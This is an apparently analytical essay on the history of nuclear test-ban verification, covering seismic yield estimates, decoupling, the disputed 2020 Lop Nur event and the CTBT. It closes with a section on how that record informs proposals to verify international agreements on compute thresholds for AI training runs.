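If t* is 0.2 seconds greater under Nevada than under Kazakhstan, which is plausible, a one-cycle-per-second P-wave from a Nevada test arrives with 53 per cent of the amplitude it would have had from Kazakhstan. The logarithm of 0.53 is about −0.27, so the Nevada test's measured magnitude is lower by about 0.27 units. The rock immediately around the bomb explains much of the rest, because water-filled tuff and hard rock transmit different shares of an explosion's energy.

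American analysts began correcting for this in the 1970s, so officials and their critics mostly argued about the size of the correction. At 150 kt the two formulas differ by 0.4 of a unit. An analyst who corrected for only half of that would estimate a 150 kt Soviet test at about 260 kt, which would still look like cheating.

Random error added to the confusion. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted measurements accurate to within a factor of two. At that accuracy, an explosion of exactly 150 kt has about a one in five chance of reading above 200 kt, and ten such explosions have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one reading that high. A state testing right up to the limit would therefore produce a few high readings without exceeding it. Analysts can average out random errors over many tests, but not the error from a wrong formula, which shifts every estimate in the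 same direction.

Seismologists outside the government found a way to check the correction without Soviet help. Surface waves have about one-twentieth the frequency of P-waves, so the same absorption weakens them very little (about 3 per cent in the example above). In 1984 Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes estimated the yields of Soviet tests from surface waves and used them to calibrate the P-wave magnitudes. They avoided explosions that had released much natural strain in the surrounding rock, since that distorts surface waves. They estimated that the seven largest tests were nearly identical in size and close to 150 kt, roughly as expected if the Soviet Union was obeying the cap and testing up to it. However, Sykes had long argued for a test ban, and the Soviet government had not yet published any yields for comparison.

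In 1986 the CIA changed its method for estimating Soviet yields, which lowered the estimates by about 20 per cent. The administration continued to report a likely violation.

### The joint experiment of 1988

By then the administration had said it would be satisfied if it could measure Soviet tests on site with CORRTEX, a method that American officials said was accurate to within about 30 per cent. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the device. The explosion's shock wave crushes and shorts the cable, starting at the nearest point and moving outwards. An instrument at the surface repeatedly sends pulses down the cable and times their echoes to measure how much cable is left. The faster the cable shortens, the faster the shock is moving through the rock, and the larger the yield.

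The host had to announce the test and let foreigners drill beside it, so the method could not detect a secret explosion. It improved verification of a cap on yields but did not make a total ban any easier to verify. American supporters of a ban suspected that this was why the administration insisted on it. Still, the request was specific, and the Soviet Union could meet it.

In September 1987 the two governments agreed to settle verification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties first and then negotiate further limits on testing, with a complete end to testing as the ultimate goal. In the Joint Verification Experiment, each side then measured an explosion at the other's test site, the Soviets in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the Americans at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both explosions were planned for between 100 and 150 kt. For the first time, Western seismologists had both the magnitude of a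 large Soviet test and a yield that Americans had measured themselves. The result supported the larger correction for Kazakhstan.

One explosion is weak evidence for a formula. The next year, though, Soviet scientists published the yields of dozens of earlier tests at Semipalatinsk, which also supported the larger correction. The scientists had an interest in clearing their government, but false yields would have had to match both the surface waves and the joint experiment. The 1992 formula for Balapan draws on these data.

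In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of any test planned above 50 kt, and in September the Senate approved both treaties by 98 to 0. They took effect on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test seven weeks earlier, so the Americans never measured a Soviet test under the new rules.

Governments have a mixed record of keeping to the verification requirements they stated beforehand. The Reagan administration, citing smaller Soviet warheads, tightened the accuracy it required from a factor of two to about 30 per cent. The Soviets met the higher requirement, and the United States ratified without raising it again.

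The United States did not keep the rest of the 1987 agreement, which had promised negotiations on further testing limits once verification was settled. In January 1990 the Bush administration announced that it had not found any further limits that would serve American security, and it gave no seismological reason. The Reagan administration had already said that a complete ban would have to wait until the United States no longer relied on nuclear deterrence, and until there were deep cuts in weapons, better verification, more confidence-building measures and a better balance of conventional forces. Only one of these five conditions concerned detecting tests, so continuing to oppose a ban after detection improved was consistent with the stated policy.

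### The 1996 treaty

The United States stopped testing in September 1992 because of a law Congress passed that autumn. The law imposed a nine-month pause, allowed only a few tests after that, and required testing to end in 1996 if other countries also stopped. President Clinton extended the pause in 1993 and never carried out the permitted tests.

The laboratories then changed their position. The government offered them a programme costing about $4.5 billion a year to keep old warheads reliable without test explosions, using computer simulation, laser facilities and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Their directors accepted it, with reservations. Clinton also adopted new safeguards modelled on those of 1963, including the right to leave the treaty if he could no longer certify an essential warhead.

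Negotiations on the treaty began in Geneva in January 1994. One question was whether to exempt very small explosions. The United States had wanted to allow experiments of up to four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT equivalent, and other nuclear powers wanted higher limits. In August 1995 Clinton came out for a ban with no threshold, later known as the zero-yield standard. This gave the treaty a simple rule and made it easier for non-nuclear states to accept. It also meant that no network could ever fully verify the treaty, since an explosion equal to a few kilograms of TNT is more than 100,000 times smaller than the 500 tons the CTBTO now says it can detect.

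The negotiators agreed on stronger inspection rules than any before them had. Any member can request an inspection, which goes ahead if 30 of the 51 states on the treaty's executive council agree. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, five times the area in the Soviet proposal that would have missed the Gnome test. Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

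### The Senate vote of 1999

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, took no action on it for two years. When Democrats demanded action in the autumn of 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered a vote within two weeks. The Democrats accepted, found that they did not have the votes, and tried to withdraw. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking for a postponement, but a few opponents of the treaty insisted on going ahead. On 13 October the Senate rejected it, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. It needed 67 to pass.

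Opponents mainly argued that nobody yet knew whether simulation could replace testing, and that nobody could verify a ban with no threshold. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported earlier arms treaties, made both arguments. Shortly before the vote, the *Washington Post* reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance.

Opponents used decoupling to support the second argument. They said that a tester could muffle an explosion by a factor of 70, Sterling's figure, so that a 70 kt test would look like a 1 kt test and the treaty's network would miss it.

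The first half of this claim is more plausible than it sounds. The signal from a fully decoupled test is proportional to its yield, and scaling up from Sterling's 0.38 kt with the Balapan formula gives a 70 kt decoupled test the same signal as a tamped test of about 1.4 kt. But that signal would have a magnitude of about 4.6 and be more than twenty times stronger than the weakest signal the network can detect and locate in Eurasia and North America. The tester would also need a cavity of nearly 5 million cubic metres, a sphere more than 200 metres across. The expert studies had dismissed anything close to this size.

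A more careful opponent could have said that a state with suitable salt deposits might hide a test of a few kilotons, and that a test below 1 kt might escape detection more easily. The studies of the time mostly supported that. The Senate spent little time on the separate question of whether such tests mattered.

Few of the treaty's opponents in 1999 had said what would win their support, so it is hard to say that they later changed their conditions. Some had never supported a ban on any terms. Others said it was too early to judge the simulation programme, an objection that time could settle. The laboratories have since certified the warheads every year without a nuclear explosion, yet no president has brought the treaty back for a vote. Clinton asked John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to find out what would reassure the doubters. In January 2001 Shalikashvili proposed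 that the Senate and the administration review the treaty together every ten years and withdraw if it no longer served the country. The new Bush administration opposed the treaty and did not take up the proposal. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification but never had the votes. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification.

### Accusations about very small tests

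In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, head of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia was probably not observing its nuclear testing moratorium in a way consistent with zero yield. Asked whether Russia had done such a test, he said it had the capability. Two weeks later his agency said the US government had assessed that Russia had conducted tests that produced a nuclear yield. The agency published no evidence, and Russia denied the charge.

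Seismologists could neither confirm nor refute the alleged tests, which would have been far below the network's detection limit. Inspectors might have found something, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. Kommersant's *МИД РФ счел «туманными» перспективы вступления в силу запрета ядерных испытаний* adds that until then states have no legal duty even to send the network their data. As with the 150 kt cap, a state that stayed out of a treaty because it doubted the verification kept the strongest verification measures from taking effect.

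Russia made it harder for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to take effect in 2023, when it withdrew its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in November 2026. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them, including China, have not.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". The order was confusing because the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads and already does so without nuclear explosions. Some people thought he meant missile tests. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, note that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary did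 not clarify the order. Trump said that Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan were testing. Russia denied this, and President Putin said that Russia would test if the United States did.

From 1958 to 1999, American officials cited possible hidden tests as a reason not to sign or ratify a ban, but Trump later cited alleged hidden tests as a reason for the United States to test again. The experts interviewed in *Experts* (Losey 2025) agreed that other countries would follow an American test and so get a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. That objection holds even if the accusations are true, because the United States has by far the most test data and would gain less from new explosions than its rivals.

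The US government has also funded work on detection. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, set off a chemical explosion under the Nevada test site to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA (2026)). Engineers had placed a large charge in a chamber about 300 metres down to imitate a decoupled test. MK's *США провели учения по поиску слабых ядерных взрывов* (2026) lists seismometers, accelerometers, electromagnetic and infrasound sensors and samplers for radioactive tracers among the instruments. The experiment resembles those the Berkner panel and Leith had asked for. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links it to the accusation that China is testing in secret.

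As of mid-November 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive tests. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reported in October that Washington had still not said clearly whether it would. Report's *В РФ заявили, что ответят на возобновление ядерных испытаний США* (2026) said that Russia's envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, repeated on 15 November that Moscow would respond in kind if the United States resumed testing. Four days later Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in China and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The parts of their statement in The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard* do not mention testing.

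### Why a total ban took so long

Thirty-eight years passed between the Geneva experts' report and the treaty of 1996, and people who know the record well explain the delay differently.

Some of the opposition to a test ban came from honest technical doubt. In 1959 American officials had only two usable explosions to judge from and a sound new theory of evasion, so a careful government could reasonably have hesitated. It could still reasonably hesitate today over tests below a few hundred tons. Technical doubt explains much less of the opposition in the 1970s and 1980s. Richards and Zavales found that witnesses before Congress often gave estimates of American monitoring ability that later proved too pessimistic, whereas errors caused by ignorance alone should have been optimistic as well as pessimistic.

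Soviet secrecy also delayed a total ban, most clearly between 1961 and 1963, when Moscow withdrew its offer of inspections and then would not discuss how they would work. Secrecy explains less after that, since the Soviet Union accepted ten monitoring stations in 1978 and let Americans drill beside its bombs in 1988, and neither concession led to a total ban. Soviet openness may still have been necessary, since it is hard to imagine the Senate voting 98 to none in 1990 without the joint experiment.

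The wish of laboratories and military commanders to go on testing explains more episodes than either of these. It explains why three of the 1963 safeguards protected the weapons programme, why Carter shortened the duration of his proposed ban, and why the Bush administration refused further limits in 1990, when verification of the cap was no longer in dispute. The best evidence comes from the years when this resistance weakened. By 1995 the laboratories had accepted a ban stricter than any American government had proposed before, although detection had not suddenly improved since 1990. By then the Cold War had ended, Congress had stopped the tests, and the laboratories had a well-funded alternative. But the laboratories and commanders could not have blocked a ban alone. Kennedy, Carter and Clinton all had military advisers who disliked a comprehensive ban, and only Clinton signed one.

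In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that governments settle what counts as adequate verification politically. Seismologists can say how likely a network is to catch a 1 kt test, but whether that is good enough depends on what people think of the other side, the weapons and the treaty. In her account, verification becomes adequate when enough people, at home and in the other capital, agree that it is. Van der Vink and Paine, in their article of the same name, accuse opponents of misrepresenting the science. Gallagher's argument holds even if everyone involved was sincere, so it better fits the Geneva scientists of 1959.

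A political explanation fits every episode, but it may be too easy, since any outcome could count as political. It can still be tested against the record. If technical confidence had decided the matter, Senate support should have risen as the networks improved. In 1990 all 98 senators who voted approved the 1974 cap on test yields, which American instruments could check with Soviet help. Nine years later, with a prototype of the worldwide network already running, only 48 voted for the ban. The ban was harder to verify, so the comparison is imperfect. The 1974 cap offers a better test because its limit stayed the same while seismologists became better at measuring Soviet yields. The administration in office in 1974 found the accuracy adequate, but the one in office in 1982 did not, even though the measurements had improved.

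## The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

When the United States accused Russia of secret tests in 2019, it didn't identify a specific test. The State Department later conceded that it did not know how many there had been, "if any", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. The department was even less definite about China, saying in August 2019 that it had "probably" carried out weapon-related tests or experiments the year before. When some newspapers reported that the department's next assessment had found that China was testing, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, pointed out that the department had reached no such conclusion.

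In February 2026 American officials said that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled the explosion by decoupling. They later specified the minute. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China broke its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 treaty. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires* describes it as the first public American claim about a specific Chinese test. It also seems to be the first time any government has said that decoupling hid a particular test, though that claim appears in neither article.

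### The accusation and the replies

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one that produced a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020. He also said that China was preparing for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide its activities. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired the day before, and most of his speech argued for a new agreement that would include China. The official text is DiNanno (2026), in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*.

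He gave no evidence or size for the 2020 test. He used "hundreds of tons" to describe tests that China was preparing, but the CTBTO's reply that day conflated these with the 2020 test. The CTBTO said that its stations had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion on 22 June 2020, and that more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

On 11 February Lin Jian, a spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. DiNanno had made that charge easier to bring by presenting the accusation as an explanation of President Trump's order to test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

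Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that station PS23 at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 signal at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time from close to Lop Nur, China's test site (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New*, 2026). He saw very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, because it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast, in which engineers usually set off a row of charges one after another. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Yeaw would not say how large the test was or whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic record.

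The CTBTO then confirmed that its network had detected two very small events at that minute, 12 seconds apart, but said that it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. By mid-July it had issued no further press statement about them. American claims had meanwhile widened. UNITED24 Media, relaying a *Washington Post* report of 9 March, said that US intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small tests in recent years.

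### What the instruments recorded

The CTBTO's two February statements seem to contradict each other. The organisation first reported no event consistent with an explosion, then eleven days later reported two events with coordinates. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, finds the reason for the change unclear. The most likely reason is that nobody had given a time for the alleged test until Yeaw did, and the CTBTO's analysts apparently looked at the signals from 09:18 only afterwards. Kitov found that the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin, which lists the events its analysts have confirmed, had only one event that day in a wide area around Lop Nur. It was a magnitude 3.87 event at 10:38, eighty minutes after the alleged test. A station had recorded the signals from 09:18, but they were not in the bulletin.

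The location is uncertain. Yeaw put the explosion "right near" the test site, but Osugi says the CTBTO's coordinates are well over 100 km from the site. The coordinates of the two events are also about 59 km apart, which is strange if both signals came from one test, as officials say.

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, independently found the 09:18 signal but said it could not locate the source precisely, as it had a good record from only one station. With a single station, analysts have to use the way the wave crosses the instruments to estimate the source's direction, and the delay between the P-waves and the S-waves to estimate its distance. Makanchi is more than 720 km from Lop Nur, so an error of five degrees in the direction would shift the estimated location by about 63 km. The coordinates therefore can't establish whether the events happened at the test site.

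NORSAR found some support for an explosion, because the P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves. But it added that natural earthquakes can look the same, especially at a single station. An earthquake sends out its S-waves unevenly, and one station may lie where they are weak. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that he saw no strong, conclusive evidence, and NORSAR said it "cannot confirm or refute" the allegation.

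Seismologists can tell earthquakes from explosions much better when the signal is stronger. In February 2022 a magnitude 4.8 event close to the test site produced waves about 110 times larger than those of the 2020 event. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, found that its waveforms looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, has also been willing to rule out a test when he thinks the evidence allows it. In April 2026, according to Rudaw, he rejected social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in 2024 were secret tests.

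Small events are also common around Lop Nur. Kitov wrote his study before he knew the time of the alleged test, so he searched the network's records for all of 21 to 23 June. He compared them with the waveforms of 76 events from the CTBTO's bulletin and found 30 small events, 12 of them on 22 June. The bulletin had listed only one of the 30, at 10:38. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00 and only one between midnight and 06:00. Earthquakes occur at all hours, so he concluded that most of the events were mine blasts and other industrial activity. If his times are in GMT, the alleged test also falls between 06:00 and 15:00. He did not identify any of the 30 as a test.

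Satellite images were also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the very large site, or in the same area without leaving visible signs. They also searched earthquake databases and found only a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 km away, at 6:38 pm local time. If that is Beijing time, it corresponds to 10:38 GMT, so this is almost certainly the event in the CTBTO's bulletin.

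### How large the explosion would have been

The formula for Balapan gives a rough yield for a tamped explosion:

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −2.27

The yield Y is then 0.0054 kt, or about 5 tons. NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tons. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, an August 2026 paper from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, puts the State Department's estimate at 10 tons.

If China decoupled the test, the true yield was larger than 5 tons, and how much larger depends on what the decoupling factor measures. Liang, like many writers, treats it as a reduction in apparent yield, which means multiplying the 5 tons by the factor. But the factor measured at Sterling, about 70, was a reduction in the seismic wave's amplitude. Applying it to amplitude means adding log₁₀ 70, or 1.85, to the magnitude, which gives 4.60, and then converting that magnitude to a yield.

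| Assumption | Yield, if apparent yield is reduced | Yield, if wave amplitude is reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Tamped | about 5 tons | about 5 tons |
| Decoupled in rock, factor 20 to 40 | about 110 to 220 tons | about 290 to 740 tons |
| Decoupled in salt, factor 70 | about 380 tons | about 1.6 kt |

The 1.6 kt estimate is somewhat too high because the amplitude factor shrinks as the yield grows. Correcting for this lowers it to about 1.1 kt. Dando similarly told Brumfiel that a decoupled explosion might have had a yield of hundreds of tons or even a kiloton.

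The rows for rock are more relevant if the test took place at Lop Nur, the known site. Liang notes that China's past underground tests there were in granite or other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez call Lop Nur geologically suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake, but a salt lake at the surface does not mean that there is thick salt at the depth where a tester would dig. Kitov gives a decoupling factor of only 5 to 10 for long chambers similar to tunnels, which would make the yield about 25 to 55 tons, or 45 to 115 tons if the factor applies to amplitude rather than yield.

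All of these yields are uncertain. Seismologists fitted the formula to explosions at a Soviet site, and a 10 kt test is nearly 2,000 times as powerful as the 5 tons it gives here. The formula for Nevada's wet volcanic rock gives a tamped yield of about 36 tons for the same magnitude, seven times as much. Yeaw also did not say which magnitude scale he was using. If the reading of 2.75 is wrong by a quarter of a unit, which can easily happen with a single distant station, the yield is wrong by a factor of two.

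The engineering, at least, is feasible. By Leith's figures, a 200-ton test in hard rock needs a cavity of about 6,600 cubic metres, which miners could dig as a chamber 10 metres wide, 10 metres high and 66 metres long. His review found little to stop a careful evader below 1 kt, and the alleged test would fall in that range under nearly every assumption in the table.

### How decoupling makes weak evidence look stronger

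Even if Yeaw is right that the signal came from a single explosion and not a row of mining charges, the explosion could have been chemical. Five tons of chemical explosive is an ordinary quantity for a mine or a weapons laboratory, and the 1996 treaty allows chemical explosions and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Radioactive material would be direct evidence of a nuclear test, but Osugi notes that nobody has announced finding any.

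Assuming that the explosion was decoupled makes the signal look far more alarming, because it raises the estimated yield from 5 tons to several hundred. SWP's paper multiplies the State Department's 10 tons by 20 to 40 to get 200 to 400 tons, then argues that a yield this large strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since the chemical explosions in permitted experiments are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is only that large if China decoupled the explosion, and the main reason to think China did so is the belief that it was hiding a nuclear test.

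SWP also interprets the second signal as the collapse of the cavity. This could be consistent with Yeaw's single explosion, but it fits badly with the rest of the theory. Decoupling works best when the cavity wall springs back undamaged, and a cavity that caved in within 12 seconds would probably have muffled the explosion poorly. The CTBTO's coordinates also put the two events 59 km apart, so the second can't be a collapse at the site of the first unless the coordinates are badly wrong. In that case, they can't support any claim about where the events took place.

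The paper concedes that the evidence is inconclusive, but it treats China's failure to give a convincing explanation as evidence against China. This is weak evidence, because China is secretive about its nuclear forces in general and would probably refuse to explain a mine blast too. China and Russia both declined when the Biden administration invited the other nuclear powers to send observers to the Nevada test site.

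These readings leave very little that could count against the accusation. A weak signal fits a muffled test, a missing signal would fit a better muffled one, and unchanged satellite images fit a carefully hidden one. The accusation could still be true, since decoupling works and a state that used it would leave evidence much like this. But quarry blasting would also leave such evidence, and an analyst cannot use the theory to determine which of the two occurred.

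American officials may have better evidence than they have published. DiNanno said that the Chinese military hid its tests because it knew they broke China's commitments. Seismic data can't show a motive, so he must have had other intelligence or inferred the motive from the alleged hiding. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Brumfiel that he takes the claim seriously, both because it may rest on secret intelligence and because China has added housing and at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur. SWP notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian sites.

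China also has a motive to test. It has carried out only 45 known tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States, and it is expanding its arsenal and may want new low-yield warheads. The American administration has a motive to make the accusation, since it wants to justify testing on an equal basis. Neither motive is strong evidence of what happened at 09:18.

The case gives supporters of a test ban some evidence that very small explosions could be detected. A station more than 700 km away recorded a signal equivalent to that of a tamped explosion of about 5 tons, roughly a hundredth of the 500 tons that the CTBTO promises to detect. A state planning a decoupled test has to expect that a station may record its signal and that other governments can search the archive years later. But the analysts seem to have needed to know the exact minute to find the signal, and they could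 not determine what caused it.

Sceptics can reply that if the accusation is true, China tested a weapon design with a yield of perhaps several hundred tons and the worst consequence was an argument over one faint recording. This objection predates the network. Yeaw quoted Paul Robinson, a former head of Sandia, who told senators considering the treaty in 1999 that the United States would be at an "intolerable disadvantage" if rivals could test below the level it could detect.

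Yeaw's use of the evidence is harder to defend. He criticised the CTBTO for claiming it could detect any test anywhere, yet the only evidence he offered came from one of its stations. He also drew a confident conclusion from a record that the CTBTO and NORSAR both found insufficient. On the public evidence, he accused China on less proof than a network would need to clear it. Outside seismologists could use surface waves from large explosions to check the Reagan administration's charge against the Soviet Union, but they have no such check for an event this small.

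### What an inspection could have added

On 23 February Floyd returned to the matter at the Conference on Disarmament, saying that the monitoring network "was never meant to stand alone" (Floyd 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). The treaty also provides for consultations between governments, on-site inspections and voluntary measures to build confidence, which he said were the tools for disputes over events too small for the network to settle.

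Osugi describes how they might have worked. The United States could have asked China for an explanation, directly or through the CTBTO, and requested an inspection if the answer was unsatisfactory. Inspectors would then have looked for evidence of a nuclear explosion near the source of the signal. Chemical blasts do not produce radioactive fission gas, so finding it would have shown that the explosion was nuclear, which the seismic data could not show. Failing to find any would have been less conclusive, because a small test in a well-sealed cavity might not leak.

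Inspectors would have had to come quickly to detect xenon-133, one of the main gases they would seek. It loses half its radioactivity about every five days, so none would have remained by the time DiNanno spoke in 2026. Inspectors could still have looked for a cavity or drilled for longer-lived debris, but they would have needed to know where to drill. A request in the summer of 2020 would also have had to persuade the treaty's executive council on the basis of a faint signal from one station.

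The treaty's 1,000-square-kilometre limit on the search area would also have been a problem. A circle that size is only about 36 km across and could not contain both positions the CTBTO calculated, let alone the test site. Gnome's miscalculated position had raised the same difficulty in 1961. Inspectors at Lop Nur would have needed satellite images or other intelligence to choose where to search.

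None of this was possible because the treaty is not in force. China and the United States are both among the nine states that must ratify it before it can take effect. They could still have agreed on a visit by themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for their joint experiment in 1988.

Several people have since proposed voluntary steps of this kind. Osugi suggests that China could announce chemical explosions above 300 tons in advance, as the treaty provides, though that would not have covered a 5-ton blast. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports the treaty, wants technical talks with China and Russia on ways to detect and deter very small tests, according to the association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. Rodgers and Bermudez propose visits to the American, Russian and Chinese sites in turn. If the administration insists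 on testing, they would accept an agreement that allowed monitored tests below perhaps 500 tons. This would revive the idea of a threshold, which the United States proposed in 1960. They admit that it would weaken the norm against testing, but prefer it to unrestrained testing in secret.

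## Arguments that carry the test-ban record over to AI agreements

Some proposals to limit artificial intelligence by treaty also use a threshold. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres, and more computation has generally produced more capable models. Governments could therefore agree to declare, limit or forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, known as a compute threshold. Proponents must explain how rival states would check compliance, and several writers have looked for an answer in the history of nuclear arms control.

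### Who uses the test ban, and for what

Most papers that apply nuclear precedents to AI draw on agreements other than the test ban. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, took lessons from five security arrangements, which include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) but not the test ban. IAEA inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the agency's methods one by one, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) builds on an IAEA framework. The IAEA is a sensible model because its inspectors count a material that states may lawfully hold and check that none is missing, and AI inspectors would have to do much the same with chips.

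Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, compares test bans with treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and with limits on American and Russian arsenals. He finds that the strongest verification system in each group has had no known major failure, although weaker earlier systems had some. Iraq nearly built a weapon at secret sites that the IAEA's rules did not cover, and governments then strengthened the rules. Baker concludes that states should start with an incomplete verification system for AI and give it the legal authority to close its gaps quickly.

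The test ban offers less support for this advice than his other cases do. Governments started with an incomplete treaty in 1963, but Kennedy had to promise a large programme of underground tests to get it through the Senate, and a total ban took another 33 years. Baker's favourable assessment of test-ban monitoring also depends on no country having successfully hidden a test, and he concedes that the public would not know about a well-kept secret.

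In Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, an interview from 2026, two researchers at American think tanks use the test ban as an encouraging example. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, says that seismic monitoring allowed governments to ban underground tests, and that no signatory has tested since. The US government disputes that Russia and China have not tested. Fist also leaves out that the 1996 treaty created the worldwide monitoring network, although negotiators could already watch a prototype. A total ban probably required the technology to exist first, but governments refused one for decades while the technology improved.

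Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, says in the same interview that a RAND physicist and others doubted whether anyone could tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and that their doubts slowed the ban until the monitoring system proved to work. Her account merges two objections. The RAND physicist, Albert Latter, argued that a cavity could muffle a test, an effect called decoupling. The pessimistic forecasts about telling tests from earthquakes came mainly from Romney's analysis of the Hardtack II records. Seismologists largely solved the earthquake problem, but their experiments confirmed decoupling, at about a quarter of the strength that Latter had calculated. Someone who hears only Egan's version will expect research to remove the objections to AI verification, but in the test-ban case it left the decoupling objection in place, though weakened.

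Since 2025 writers have added a good deal of detail about what inspectors would check and how. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, tested possible agreements against four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can spread a large training run over many data centres with little loss.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given amount of computation achieves much more.
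- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that work.

On these assumptions, they judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years if they built special monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides oversee. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to stay very hard to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already argued that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as proof that rivals can develop verification together while they compete.

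### Daley's loop

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes the most use of the decoupling dispute itself. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Companies would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and a joint technical body would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access when something did not match. The agreement would only give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping anyone's capabilities, and Daley assumes that both would want that warning.

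Daley accepts that decoupling was "real, not invented". Its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treat any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban, while supporters could stress how hard the evasion would be. Daley expects the same dispute over a compute threshold. He expects people to ask how large a hidden run the monitors must be able to catch, with what probability and how quickly. Some of these questions, he thinks, will expose real defects, and others will be attempts to kill the treaty.

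The distinctive part of his argument is a loop with four steps:

1. A state fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what the monitors can see.
2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Officials and legislators in the other country use the doubt to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

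Daley thinks AI speeds this up, because the software that helps a monitor find a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. A series of simple reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what a rival could learn from the stored data years later with better software. A more capable monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

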